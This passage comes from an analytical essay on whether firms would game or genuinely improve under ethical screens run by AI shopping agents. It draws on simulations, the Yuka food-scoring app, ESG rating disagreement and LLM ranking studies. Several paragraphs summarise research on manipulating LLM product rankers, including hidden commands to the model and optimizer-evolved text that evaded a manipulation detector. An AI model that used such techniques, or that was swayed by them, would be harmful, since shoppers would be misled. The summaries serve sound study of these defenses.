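Hedden and Raghavan add that polyculture can favor whoever has the most resources. In a model by Peng and Garg that they cite, candidates who submit more applications tend to get better matches under polyculture but not under monoculture, and wealthier people can usually submit more. Similarly, a national retailer could afford to learn the quirks of five screens, while a small shop might struggle with one. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture's relationship to strategic behavior is too complex to reduce to a single effect, and that it gives no compelling reason to prefer polyculture. They argue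 for this view rather than test it experimentally, but the worked example supports it, since splitting a screen helps in some cases but a well-funded operator or a strict ensemble can do just as well.

### Simulations of similar agents

Affonso simulated a market in which many consumers rely on the same AI agent. Human shoppers differ, so a sales trick that works on some fails on others, but a shared agent responds to a given trick the same way every time. The simulation had six sellers of different quality, a platform that ranked their products and a shopping agent. The agent, a formula rather than a real language model, scored each product on quality and price, then added bonuses for things like a high position, a badge or a manipulative description. The sizes of the bonuses were based on published studies of AI models' biases. Over 20,000 rounds, the sellers learned by trial and error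 how much to manipulate their descriptions and how much to bid for a better position. The platform learned how far to let bids, rather than quality, determine the ranking.

Consumer surplus (the quality of the purchase minus its price) fell by 37.1% when the platform and the sellers both learned, and by 27.0% when only the platform did. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned and the platform kept ranking by quality. In a further test, sellers' learning helped consumers even when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking score, and did serious harm only when the ranking ignored quality. Using an agent without biases removed nearly all of the harm.

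The harm from sellers' gaming therefore depended on the platform profiting from their bids, and a common target alone was not enough to cause it. This suggests paying close attention to whether an ethical screen's operator takes money from the firms it grades.

The simulation provides less evidence on the three premises. Affonso attributes the benefit to consumers to better sellers earning more per sale, which lets them invest more in their descriptions. But the payoff formula includes no cost for manipulation, so the simulation cannot test how the cost of gaming affects sellers' choices. The simulation also fixed each seller's quality, so sellers could not improve it.

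Affonso did not compare one shared agent with several different ones. The closest test mixed consumers who had the full biases with consumers whose biases were half as strong. Harm was 36% when everyone had the full biases, 28% when three-quarters had the weaker biases and 22% when everyone had the weaker biases. Both groups had the same kinds of bias, so the mixture changed how strong the biases were but not which ones sellers could exploit.

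In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used language models to study how far similar agents concentrate their demand. Every day for thirty simulated days, fifty agents each chose from up to twenty trucking companies, based on price, customer ratings, capacity and specialty. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability.

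On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier. For a given set of carriers, all three companies' models had the same favorite. When the fifty agents were divided among the three models, the top three carriers ended up with 41% of recent first choices, compared with 46% when every agent used OpenAI's model. The mixed version had only five runs, so that difference could easily be chance. If ethical screens behaved the same way, firms might face something close to a single target even if three AI companies had separate screens, and the n in the worked example would be smaller than the number of companies.

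The concentration didn't last. The favorite carrier ran out of trucks, so the agents had to use their second and third choices, and its price rose until many of them stopped asking for it. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. A similar effect would reduce the benefit of passing a screen that only demotes firms, since a demoted firm could still win customers when its rivals sold out or raised their prices. A screen that excludes firms would block those sales. The effect may also be weaker in online shopping, because a large retailer is less likely than a trucking company to run out of capacity in a day.

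Ezaki and colleagues consider the first-day result an upper bound because all fifty agents used the same prompt template. The simulated carriers adjusted their prices by a fixed rule and never tried to win over the agents. Ezaki and colleagues expect strategic carriers would probably make the concentration worse, for instance by using AI to write pitches that appeal to AI buyers. But neither simulation let sellers choose between gaming and improving, so evidence on that choice has to come from real shared ratings, such as the food-scoring app Yuka's.

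## A widely shared screen in practice: the Yuka food-scoring app

Yuka is a phone app that scores food and cosmetics from 0 to 100 when a shopper scans the barcode. It launched in France in 2017 and had 85 million users in 15 countries by July 2026, according to Yuka's *Press Kit* (2026). It is the closest existing case of one set of criteria guiding tens of millions of shoppers, though it isn't an ethical screen because it judges what is in a product, not how the maker behaves. Food makers have had almost ten years to respond to it.

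Shoppers seem to act on the scores. In Yuka's 2024 survey of more than 20,000 of its American users, 94% said they had put back products with a red rating. These people had chosen to use the app, so the figure for shoppers in general would probably be lower.

### How the score works

Nutrition counts for 60% of a food's score, additives for 30% and an organic label for 10%, according to Yuka's *How are food products rated?* The nutrition part comes from Nutri-Score, a French public health label that weighs sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories against protein, fiber, fruit and vegetables. For additives, Yuka deducts 6 points for each one it considers a limited risk (yellow), 15 for a moderate risk (orange) and 30 for a high risk (red). Any red additive caps the whole score at 49.

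That number matters because "good" starts at 50, according to Kazidomi's *The Yuka score, food and cosmetics, right on our product pages*. When a product scores lower, the app suggests only alternatives that score 50 or more. A red additive therefore leads the app to suggest rivals to a product's shoppers and keeps the product off the rivals' lists of alternatives. According to AGCM's *PS12184* (2022), a decision by the Italian competition authority, users in the country concerned must also have scanned a product at least 20 times in the past 30 days before the app will suggest it, so a small producer's product can be left out however high it scores.

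Suppose that three products are not organic and that each contains one red additive and no others. If the parts of the score simply add up, their makers face these options:

| Nutrition points (out of 60) | Keep the red additive | Remove it | Swap it for an orange one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 30 |

The first maker gains 36 points by removing one additive and goes from "mediocre" to "excellent". Only 6 of those points come from escaping the cap, and the other 30 come from avoiding the ordinary deduction. While the additive stays in, the cap cancels the reward for other improvements. The first maker could raise its nutrition points from 55 to 60 and still score 49. Halving the amount of the additive wouldn't help either, because the app counts whether an additive is present and not how much is used, according to an expert in World Cancer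 Research Fund's *Healthy new you the Yuka app review*.

### How food makers responded

In September 2019, the French supermarket chain Intermarché said it would rework about 15% of its products (Euronews, 2019). It planned to remove 142 additives from 900 own-brand products to get better Yuka scores, according to Altavia's *Intermarche changes the recipes for 900 products for Yuka*. Intermarché now says it has changed more than 3,000 products since 2017, according to G4Food's *Cum verifici cât de sănătos este un produs alimentar*, which relays a BBC report.

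By the additives criterion alone, this was an improvement, since the additives were actually removed. Whether the food became healthier depends on the additive. Intermarché's list included titanium dioxide, which the European Union banned from food in 2022. It also included glutamate, which expert committees consider safe at current levels of use, according to the World Cancer Research Fund's review. Removing glutamate may improve a product's score more than it improves anyone's health.

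The replacement ingredient matters too. DairyReporter's *Yuka drives reformulation but leaves brands in the dark* describes a yeast producer that promotes one of its products as a substitute for monosodium glutamate. If the substitute gets its taste from the same glutamate, switching to it would be gaming, even though the recipe changes, because it could raise a product's score while changing very little of what people eat.

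Yuka gives makers a free tool that scores a recipe before launch, so they can find the cheapest way to a better score. Yuka told Non-GMO Report's *Voices at the Table* that some European manufacturers use it during product development. Makers can use the tool equally well to improve a product, for example by cutting salt, or to game the score by swapping a red-rated additive for an orange-rated one that lets the product pass.

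Some brands are still puzzled by their scores. DairyReporter notes that Alpro's unsweetened oat milk gets 78 and its unsweetened soy milk gets 49, which suggests that the soy milk has hit the cap. A British brand of crisps designed as a healthy alternative scores below Doritos. Yuka declines all requests for help with improving a score because it says it must stay independent. But these brands can use the published formula and free simulator to work out why they scored badly. Yuka's refusal to advise them isn't evidence of gaming on either side.

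The clearest gaming targets shoppers rather than the score. Yuka's *Additive washing* (2026), produced with the consumer group Que Choisir Ensemble, names 20 products that advertise the absence of some additives while containing others. One brand of madeleines is advertised as free of colorings and preservatives but contains six other additives. Such claims are true but misleading. In an experiment with 473 people that Yuka cites, those who saw one inferred that other additives were missing too. The claims don't raise a product's Yuka score, because the app checks the full ingredient list. All 20 products contain at least one red additive, so none can score above 49.

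Yuka also scores products whether or not their makers agree. Nutri-Score labels, by contrast, are voluntary in France, and some brands leave them off. *Biased Voluntary Nutri-Score Labeling* (Schnedler and Vigano, 2024) finds that voluntary labels give a systematically distorted picture.

### How much of the change was Yuka's doing?

Many of the figures on Yuka's influence come from Yuka. It published a survey by the polling institute IFOP in which 78% of food manufacturers said their Yuka score influenced their recipes, and 41% said they always took it into account. Business Wire's *78% of French Food Manufacturers Now Factor Yuka Scores Into Product Formulation* reports that 200 French food professionals answered the survey online in August and September 2025. Because the survey relies on firms' descriptions of themselves, it doesn't show what they changed.

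Yuka's own database offers more direct evidence. In *Yuka study on the evolution of the number of additives in France*, Chapon, a co-founder of Yuka, compared 90,388 products with an older set of 39,161. The average number of additives had fallen by 7%, and the number of red ones by 13%. Yuka's press kit says the change took place between 2019 and 2025. Chapon did not follow the same products over time, so part of the fall could come from new products replacing old ones. The study also covers only France, which makes it hard to separate Yuka's influence from other changes there.

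Independent research confirms that French food changed but doesn't establish why. *Changes in the use of food additives in processed products*, a review of more than 30,000 products by the French food safety agency ANSES, found a general decline in the use of the most common additives. UMass Amherst reports that two of its economists, Christoph Bauner and Rajib Rahman, found, using data from 2014 to 2021, that packaged food in France became significantly healthier after Nutri-Score was introduced. Nutri-Score and Yuka both launched in 2017, so their effects are hard to separate. Yuka's US manager told DairyReporter that the app cannot claim all the credit. Intermarché's stated aim makes it very likely that Yuka caused some of the change, but nobody has shown how much.

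### The disputes over low scores

The longest dispute was over nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism but which researchers have linked to colorectal cancer. In late 2019, Yuka and two campaign groups launched a petition to ban added nitrites, and Yuka invited app users who scanned products containing nitrites to sign it. In the first half of 2021, the French cured-meat federation, FICT, and two companies owned by its vice president sued Yuka. Together they claimed €1.4 million, at a time when Yuka's net profit was €18,000.

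Yuka lost all three cases at first, and the courts ordered it to pay €95,000. In one of them, the commercial court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €25,000 in damages in September 2021 to A.B.C. Industrie, whose ham had scored 9 out of 100. The court also ordered Yuka to unlink the petition from the company's cooked meats and to stop describing nitrites as "high risk" and carcinogenic. But it refused to make Yuka revise its scoring method or remove the "bad" rating.

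In December 2022, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, in *S.A.S. YUCA C/ S.A.S. A.B.C. INDUSTRIE* (2022), reversed the whole judgment. It accepted that a score of 9 discredits a product and puts shoppers off, but found that Yuka had explained its criteria to users and that nothing showed it had departed from them to disadvantage this particular ham. The court held that freedom of expression protected the warning because it concerned a matter of public debate and had enough scientific support. The judges declined to decide whether the benefits of nitrites outweigh their risks, and held that a very bad score is not a call for a boycott. A.B.C. Industrie, which had asked for more than €1.2 million on appeal, got nothing and had to pay €20,000 toward Yuka's costs.

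Yuka also won the other two appeals. According to the law firm Vogel & Vogel (2023), the Limoges ruling tied Yuka's freedom of expression to consumers' right to know how their food affects their health. Yuka says the three plaintiffs had to pay it €100,000 altogether.

The meat makers did gain time, because for about two years Yuka had to stop warning users about the cancer risk, the news site Sifted reports. The three cases cost Yuka about €500,000, against a turnover of €1.29 million, and it might have struggled to carry on without the nearly €400,000 that its supporters donated. Chapon, Hercberg and Touvier argue in *Nutri-Score and Yuka*, a white paper on industry tactics, that lobbying "only needs to delay" to be effective. The government's plan of March 2023 also partly favoured the makers, because it aimed to reduce nitrites instead of banning them. Ligue contre le cancer (2023), one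 of the groups behind the petition, complained that this closely resembled FICT's position.

In Italy, the farming association Confagricoltura took its complaint to a regulator, AGCM, instead of a court. AGCM opened a case in November 2021. It was concerned that Yuka sorted foods into good and bad regardless of how much of them people eat, and that the app didn't make clear how its method differed from Nutri-Score. AGCM also objected that Yuka had not explained how it ordered the alternatives it suggested, although that order could strongly influence what people buy. In July 2022, AGCM accepted changes that Yuka had proposed. Sifted reports that Yuka could keep operating in Italy as long as it told users more about its method.

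The argument resumed in March 2026. *Yuka app like Nutriscore* (dell'Orefice) listed the scores of famous Italian foods, including 31 for Parma ham, 32 for Parmigiano Reggiano and 0 for mortadella from Bologna. Critics objected that the app judges every food by a 100-gram portion, though nobody eats that much olive oil at once. Yuka replied that more than 150 scientific publications support Nutri-Score. On March 30, the Italian politician Silvia Sardone submitted a written question, *Food product assessment by the Yuka app* (Sardone, 2026), asking the European Commission whether it had examined the science behind such apps and their effects on competition, and whether it had acted to protect traditional foods.

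Producers are also challenging Nutri-Score, which supplies 60% of the Yuka score. *Nutri-Score in the dock* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reported that the dairy company Lactalis challenged Nutri-Score at the EU's Court of Justice in June 2026, arguing that it discriminates against dairy products. A producer that got the Nutri-Score formula changed could improve its standing on both scores.

### What carries over to AI agents

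Yuka is an encouraging example of a shared screen producing improvement, but it has an advantage that a hiring screen would lack. It works from ingredient lists and nutrition tables, which the law requires makers to print on the package. To change its score without lying on the label, a maker usually has to change the recipe. Shoppers have no comparable list showing how a firm treats job applicants, so an operator would have to rely on audits like Kline and colleagues' or on the firm's own claims.

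Yuka also leaves the decision to the shopper, who can look up the reasons for a bad score and buy the ham anyway. The judges in Aix-en-Provence counted this in Yuka's favor, noting that users could assess the method for themselves. If an AI agent drops a product before the shopper sees it, the shopper has nothing to assess, so the agent's operator might find this defense harder to use.

Yuka's scores could easily become such a screen. Intermarché began showing them in its online store in April 2026, and they cover about 6,000 own-brand items, according to Boursorama's *Alimentation : les notes de Yuka apparaîtront bientôt sur le Drive d’Intermarché*. A shopping agent that can read those pages could leave out every product scoring below 50 without telling anyone.

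The other major difference is that Yuka scores products one at a time. Alpro's soy milk can score badly while its oat milk scores well, and a maker can fix one recipe without changing its other products. A bad grade for hiring would apply to everything the firm sells, so the firm would have more to lose and could not escape the grade by launching a better product.

The law may treat the two kinds of score differently as well. Yuka argued that A.B.C. Industrie's claim was really about defamation and had therefore come too late. The appeal court disagreed because the app had criticized a ham, not the company that made it. A screen that marks a firm down for racial discrimination criticizes the firm itself, so its operator could face a defamation claim in France.

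## Diverse screens

Yuka scores every food with the same formula, so a maker that learns to raise its score has raised it for every user at once. If shopping agents used different screens, a trick for one might fail on the others. The screens could use different AI models, different data or different values, meaning different views of which conduct matters. For a retailer that discriminates in hiring, one might expect the following:

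| What differs | Example | Does a trick carry over? | Does improvement carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Two models read the same statement about hiring | Probably | Yes |
| Data | One screen uses an audit of callbacks, another uses court settlements | Rarely | Mostly, but perhaps slowly |
| Values | One screen covers hiring, another covers animal welfare | Depends on the data | No |

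Diversity does the most good when improvement carries over and tricks don't. On paper, that favors using different data about the same conduct.

### When a trick works on more than one screen

The earlier example of a retailer with $10 million of sales assumed that it needs a new $1 million trick for every screen. Let t stand for transfer, which runs from 0, if a trick for one screen is useless on the next, to 1, if it works equally well on both. The first screen still costs $1 million to game, but each further screen costs only $1 million × (1 − t), because the retailer can reuse part of its work. Gaming n screens then costs

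$1 million × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − t)].

This retailer can pass every screen by spending $4 million to improve its hiring. It will therefore do so only if gaming the screens costs more than $4 million, which happens when n is greater than 1 + 3/(1 − t).

| Transfer (t) | Cost of gaming five screens | Improvement wins with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5m | more than 4 screens |
| 0.25 | $4m | more than 5 screens |
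| 0.5 | $3m | more than 7 screens |
| 0.75 | $2m | more than 13 screens |
| 1 | $1m | no number of screens |

Even moderate transfer makes diversity much less useful, and at t = 1 a hundred screens are no better than one. If a handful of AI companies end up with most of the shopping traffic, there may never be more than seven screens that matter.

The retailer can also choose its trick. If nine out of ten tricks work on only one screen, it can look for the one that works on more. The relevant value of t is therefore that of the best trick a firm can find, which may be much higher than the average.

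### Are different models different targets?

AI models choose differently from the same set of products. When Allouah and colleagues offered three models the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. All three favored products in the top row of the page, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right-hand side. An earlier version of Gemini had favored the bottom row. A trick that exploits one of these biases works on one model and may stop working after the next update.

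Other preferences were common to all three models, which favored products tagged "Overall Pick" and penalized those marked "Sponsored". A firm that wanted its trick to work across models would do better to seek a badge than a particular position on the page.

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewritten product descriptions work across models. The researchers collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. Five models ranked the products: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. For each of 2,000 requests, the researchers had an AI rewrite one randomly chosen listing and measured how many places the product moved.

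They first tested the simplest thing a seller might do, which is to ask a chatbot to rewrite a description so that it ranks higher. The effect depended on both the chatbot and the model doing the ranking. Claude's rewrites raised products by an average of 1.12 places when Llama did the ranking, but lowered them by 0.20 places when GPT-5 did. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered products with all five ranking models. GPT-5's rewrites raised them with all five, by between 0.13 and 0.87 places, so a seller who happened to pick GPT-5 would have benefited whichever of the five did the ranking.

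Bagga and colleagues then wrote fifteen instructions for rewriting listings in very different styles, such as an authoritative tone, foreign expressions or a short story. An AI optimizer repeatedly revised each instruction based on how four ranking models ranked the rewritten listings. By the end, all fifteen instructions gave much the same advice, which was to use words a shopper is likely to use, include relevant keywords, make the text easy to scan and stick to the facts. The revised instructions also mostly did better with GPT-5 and Claude, which were not used in the tuning.

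This is evidence of a common strategy, but the gains were small. Many of the original instructions lowered products' rankings a lot, and much of the measured progress came from undoing that harm. By the end, only four of the fifteen instructions made the average product rank higher than it did with its original listing when GPT-5 did the ranking, and only five did so with Claude. Two instructions helped with all five models, by 0.04 to 0.67 places. A seller needs only one such instruction, though, and could have used a better rewriter than GPT-4.1, the one used in this part of the study.

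Bagga and colleagues consider a clearer, accurate description an improvement, which it is for someone buying a toaster. The same rewriting would be gaming on an ethical screen. It would do no harm if the firm already hired fairly and had failed the screen only because its website didn't mention hiring, but a firm that discriminates could use the same writing advice.

As a simple defense, the ranking models were also instructed to demote manipulative descriptions and list any that looked questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested this defense against fourteen manipulative styles, including fake awards, invented statistics and hidden commands to the model. In general, the more often a model flagged a style, the lower it ranked products described in that style. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while the other three models flagged fewer.

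The researchers then used the optimizer to search for manipulative text that would escape detection. It started with styles such as extreme superlatives and emotional pressure, but its text became more neutral and factual. This plainer writing worked better than overt manipulation. Compared with the first attempts, the share of flagged listings fell by an average of 60 percentage points, and the products rose by an average of 2.2 places.

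This is good news for screens that read sellers' claims, but the defense depends on how a description reads. A calm, specific and false statement that a firm contacts Black and white applicants equally often would look just like a true one. The study also had only one seller rewriting at a time, and Bagga and colleagues don't know what would happen if many sellers competed.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, found a similar pattern with four fairly small language models. The methods that worked best on one model tended to work best on the others, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but the same method could gain over three times as much on one model as on another. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), product text tuned for one model also partly worked on three others. Nimase and colleagues' results are less reassuring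 about defenses, because several effective rewrites got past a detector they had set to flag few honest listings.

They also tried a ranking system that scores each product separately instead of comparing the whole list. It responded to the methods differently, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.59, and some edits that helped with every language model did nothing or backfired. An operator who wants tricks to fail may therefore gain more from changing the type of system than from switching to another company's chatbot.

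### Different models, shared mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

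Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Even so, as models improve, a choice between several leading ones may offer less variety than it seems to.

Later studies found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the leading models were more accurate on this test, so an operator might have to accept worse judgments to get more independent ones.

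*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that fifteen leading models were all wrong on about 3% of the questions in each of two tests. This was far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, and the gap remained with only one model per company. A trick that exploited such a shared blind spot would have a t close to 1.

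These studies don't measure t directly, because two models can misjudge the same honest firm without falling for the same trick. But the studies make it risky to assume that t is zero just because two agents have different brand names.

They also affect how many agents would exclude a firm at once. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use language models to rank résumés and interview the top quarter. If twenty employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With twenty different language models, the share was around 20%. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but a firm that failed one ethical screen for a bad reason could likewise fail most of the other nineteen.

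*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), another hiring study, helps to separate good agreement from bad. Ten models from ten providers chose which of two invented applicants to call back. The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called that person back less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

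Most of the added agreement had little to do with demographic bias. With the effects of race, gender and age averaged out, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their biases rose by 0.09. The models also gave more weight to how well an applicant matched the job. But the exclusion rate after post-training was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

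Ethical screens could agree for the same mixture of reasons. Their agreement is a success if every screen fails a retailer because its hiring is discriminatory, but not if they all misread the same ambiguous court record. An operator who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which has happened, and asking another leading model for a second opinion may not help much.

### When raters disagree about an honest firm

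Giving screens different data protects better against gaming, but the screens will sometimes disagree even about a firm that hasn't gamed anything.

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to judge how companies behave, show how large these differences can be. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for 924 firms in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. For the social part of the ratings, which comes closest to hiring, the average was 0.42.

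If scores follow a bell curve and each screen excludes the lower half of firms, two raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 will disagree on about 32% of firms, compared with about 5% for two credit raters.

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labor practices, and worked out how each rater combined them. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For example, one rater might judge labor practices by staff turnover, while another counts labor-related court cases. Differences in scope, meaning which issues a rater covers, accounted for 38%, and differences in the weight raters give each issue accounted for only 6%.

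So over half of the disagreement comes from different data about the same conduct, the kind of diversity that seemed best in theory. It would make it harder for a firm to game all six ratings. But staff turnover and court cases are both poor guides to whether a firm treats its workers fairly, and a firm that starts treating them better may improve on one measure but not the other. A lawsuit over past hiring can also take years to settle, so a reformed firm may keep failing a screen based on settlements.

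Scores within each rating were also less independent than the number of indicators suggests. A firm with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in the others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An ensemble built from one rater's scores on many issues may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

### How mixed signals affect the incentive to improve

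Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters weakens firms' incentive to improve. A firm whose raters disagree doesn't know which changes the market will reward, so it may invest too little in any of them. They present this as likely without testing it, but the retailer example shows how it could happen.

Let q be the fraction of screens the retailer passes by improving. With five screens and no transfer, gaming all of them nets $5 million, as before, while improvement nets $(10q − 4) million. Gaming therefore beats improvement alone when q is below 0.9, and improvement loses money when q is below 0.4. The retailer could also improve and then game whichever screens it still fails.

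| Screens passed by improving | Improve only | Improve, then game the rest | Game all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | $6m | $6m | $5m |
| 4 of 5 | $4m | $5m | $5m |
| 3 of 5 | $2m | $4m | $5m |
| 2 of 5 | $0 | $3m | $5m |
| 1 of 5 | −$2m | $2m | $5m |

One screen that reform doesn't satisfy is enough to remove the advantage of improving. In the second row, the retailer nets the same amount whether it reforms its hiring and games the fifth screen or games all five without reforming. A firm that refuses to game any screen nets $1 million less than either.

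This result depends on why the screens disagree. The table assumes that an improved firm fails some screens because their criteria conflict with its reforms, and that tricks tailored to each screen always work. If the screens instead failed firms at random, tricks would fail as often as improvement did, and gaming all five would net $(10q − 5) million, always $1 million less than improvement. Random failures make both options less attractive, and if q is below 0.4 the retailer will do neither. Berg and colleagues' argument is therefore a strong reason to expect less improvement when raters disagree, but a reason to expect more gaming only when their criteria conflict.

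The screens should all respond to the same reform. Audits of callbacks and interview invitations would both show fairer recruiting within months, but a count of old lawsuits would not.

### Would a single standard be better?

If disagreement discourages improvement, it may seem that everyone should use one official rating. Berg's group thinks that would be a mistake.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) warns that standardizing the ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could manipulate, and remove the incentive to find better ones.

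One of their examples is discrimination. If regulators judged firms only by the share of managers from historically disadvantaged groups, a firm could reach the right share and still mistreat the people it had promoted. It would have more to fake if regulators used several measures, such as pay, complaints and staff turnover.

They also estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a typical score, but find that the ratings still contain useful information. When they used other raters' scores to predict one rater's score, which filtered out much of that rater's individual noise, the link between ESG scores and stock returns more than doubled in strength. This suggests that several imperfect ratings together can be more informative than any one of them, though it is not evidence about gaming.

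They propose standardizing what firms disclose and letting the ratings compete. For hiring, every large firm might have to publish the same types of figures on applications, interviews and job offers, which each screen operator could interpret differently. Operators would then disagree less about the facts, so a firm that improves should pass more of their screens.

The drawback is that every screen would rely on the firm's own figures. A retailer that manipulated its interview numbers would improve its standing on every screen, so q and t would rise together. Berg and colleagues expect raters to check the disclosures and add data from third parties. An ethical screen needs both to keep t low.

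### Screens that users set

Shoppers have different ethical priorities, and better data won't change that. Berg and colleagues argue that no single score can represent them all, and they point to a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose three shoppers rank the issues like this:

| Shopper | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hiring | Animal welfare | Emissions |
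| B | Animal welfare | Emissions | Hiring |
| C | Emissions | Hiring | Animal welfare |

Two of the three users put hiring above animal welfare, two put animal welfare above emissions, and two put emissions above hiring. Each priority loses a majority vote to one of the others, so an AI company can't choose a default screen just by asking what most users want. Letting each user choose avoids the problem.

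Letting users switch whole issues on and off would probably produce more varied screens than giving them sliders for how much each issue counts. The choice of issues accounted for 38% of the divergence between ESG raters, while weights accounted for only 6%, though shoppers may well differ more in their weights than professional raters do.

Neither option does much about gaming if every user's screen draws on the same data. Suppose $6 million of the retailer's sales come from shoppers who screen for hiring, and it already passes everyone else's screens. If all of those shoppers rely on one audit, the retailer gains $5 million by gaming it but only $2 million by reforming. If they rely on five independent measures of hiring, it gains $1 million by gaming all five and still gains $2 million by reforming. Users can choose different values to screen for, but they depend on others to provide several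 independent measures of each one.

We also don't know how faithfully agents would apply users' values. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review evidence that language models tend to reproduce average preferences from their training data, which could make agents' purchases more uniform than people's. Giving a model a profile of the user can restore some variety, but models don't always follow these profiles, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and they sometimes rely on stereotypes instead. Agents may therefore be least likely to provide a personal screen for shoppers with unusual ethical views, even though those shoppers need one most.

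Simple instructions can change how agents choose, though. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to prioritize price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick" tags. If shoppers gave their agents different priorities, a firm that relied on a badge would persuade fewer agents. The agents' preference for certain page positions was harder to remove, even with an explicit instruction to ignore position.

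When users don't state ethical preferences, a shopping agent relies on its model's own leanings. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) gave five models a business ethics questionnaire 100 times each. All five rated ethics highly but differed on the statement "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters". On a scale from 1 to 9, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average agreement was 1.8, while DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 averaged 7.0 and 7.4.

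The models' apparent differences in values may not be stable enough to base a screen on. Llama also gave the highest rating, every time, to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do, which seems to conflict with its answer about stockholders. The models' answers changed considerably when the researchers asked them to respond as an employee of a company with a particular culture. A sentence or two in an AI company's hidden instructions could presumably have the same effect on a shopping agent.

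### Firms that cater to the easiest screen

A firm doesn't have to pass every screen. Suppose each of the five screens controls $2 million of a retailer's sales, and reform would cost the retailer $8 million. Two of the screens cost $500,000 each to game and the other three cost $3 million each, so only the first two are worth gaming. The retailer nets $3 million by gaming those two and $2 million by reforming, so it games them and gives up the rest of its sales. If those two screens also cost $3 million each to game, reform would be its best option.

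The weakest screens can therefore undo some of the benefit of the strong ones. The lenient ranking models in Bagga and colleagues' experiment suggest that such differences in strictness between agents are realistic. Shoppers who used a lenient agent would be harmed, since they would keep buying from a retailer that their agent wrongly presented as fair.

Catering gets easier still if firms can choose who rates them. In a variant of their college admissions example, Hedden and Raghavan let every college accept either the SAT or the ACT, so each student prepares for whichever exam suits them better and can still apply anywhere. An agent that accepts any one of several ethical certificates gives firms the same choice. A firm could pick the certificate that requires the least change, and certifiers that charge firms a fee would have a reason to make theirs easy to get.

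Credit ratings have a version of this problem, known as ratings shopping, because companies pay for their own ratings. Berg and colleagues point out that it does not apply to ESG raters, whose customers are investors. A screen operator could avoid it in the same way, by rating every firm whether or not the firm asks and charging AI companies or shoppers. Agents could also choose among the screens at random, so that a firm would not know which one to cater to.

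## Private screens

A firm can cater to the easiest screen only if it knows what the screens check. An operator may therefore prefer a private screen, where it keeps the criteria, weights or tests secret from the firms being judged. The screen's effectiveness and fairness depend on which of these the operator keeps secret.

### What an operator can hide

Suppose a screen penalizes retailers for racial discrimination in hiring, and uses fictitious applications to detect it, as Kline and colleagues did.

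| What the operator hides | What a retailer knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion | At most, that some agents have stopped recommending it | Guess what it did wrong |
| The weights and threshold | That hiring counts | Improve its hiring, without knowing how much is enough |
| Only the tests | That it must contact Black and white applicants equally often, and that someone will check | Treat every applicant fairly |

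An operator that grades retailers on fair hiring can publish that criterion but keep its tests secret, much as a school publishes the syllabus but not the exam questions. The retailer then knows what the operator expects, and because it cannot pick out the fictitious applications, it has to treat every applicant fairly. If the criterion were secret too, the retailer might respond to a bad grade by cutting its emissions, which does nothing for job applicants.

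### The case for secrecy

Public officials often defend secrecy as a way to prevent gaming. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017) reports that people who built models to detect tax fraud worried that publishing the weights would make the models less useful.

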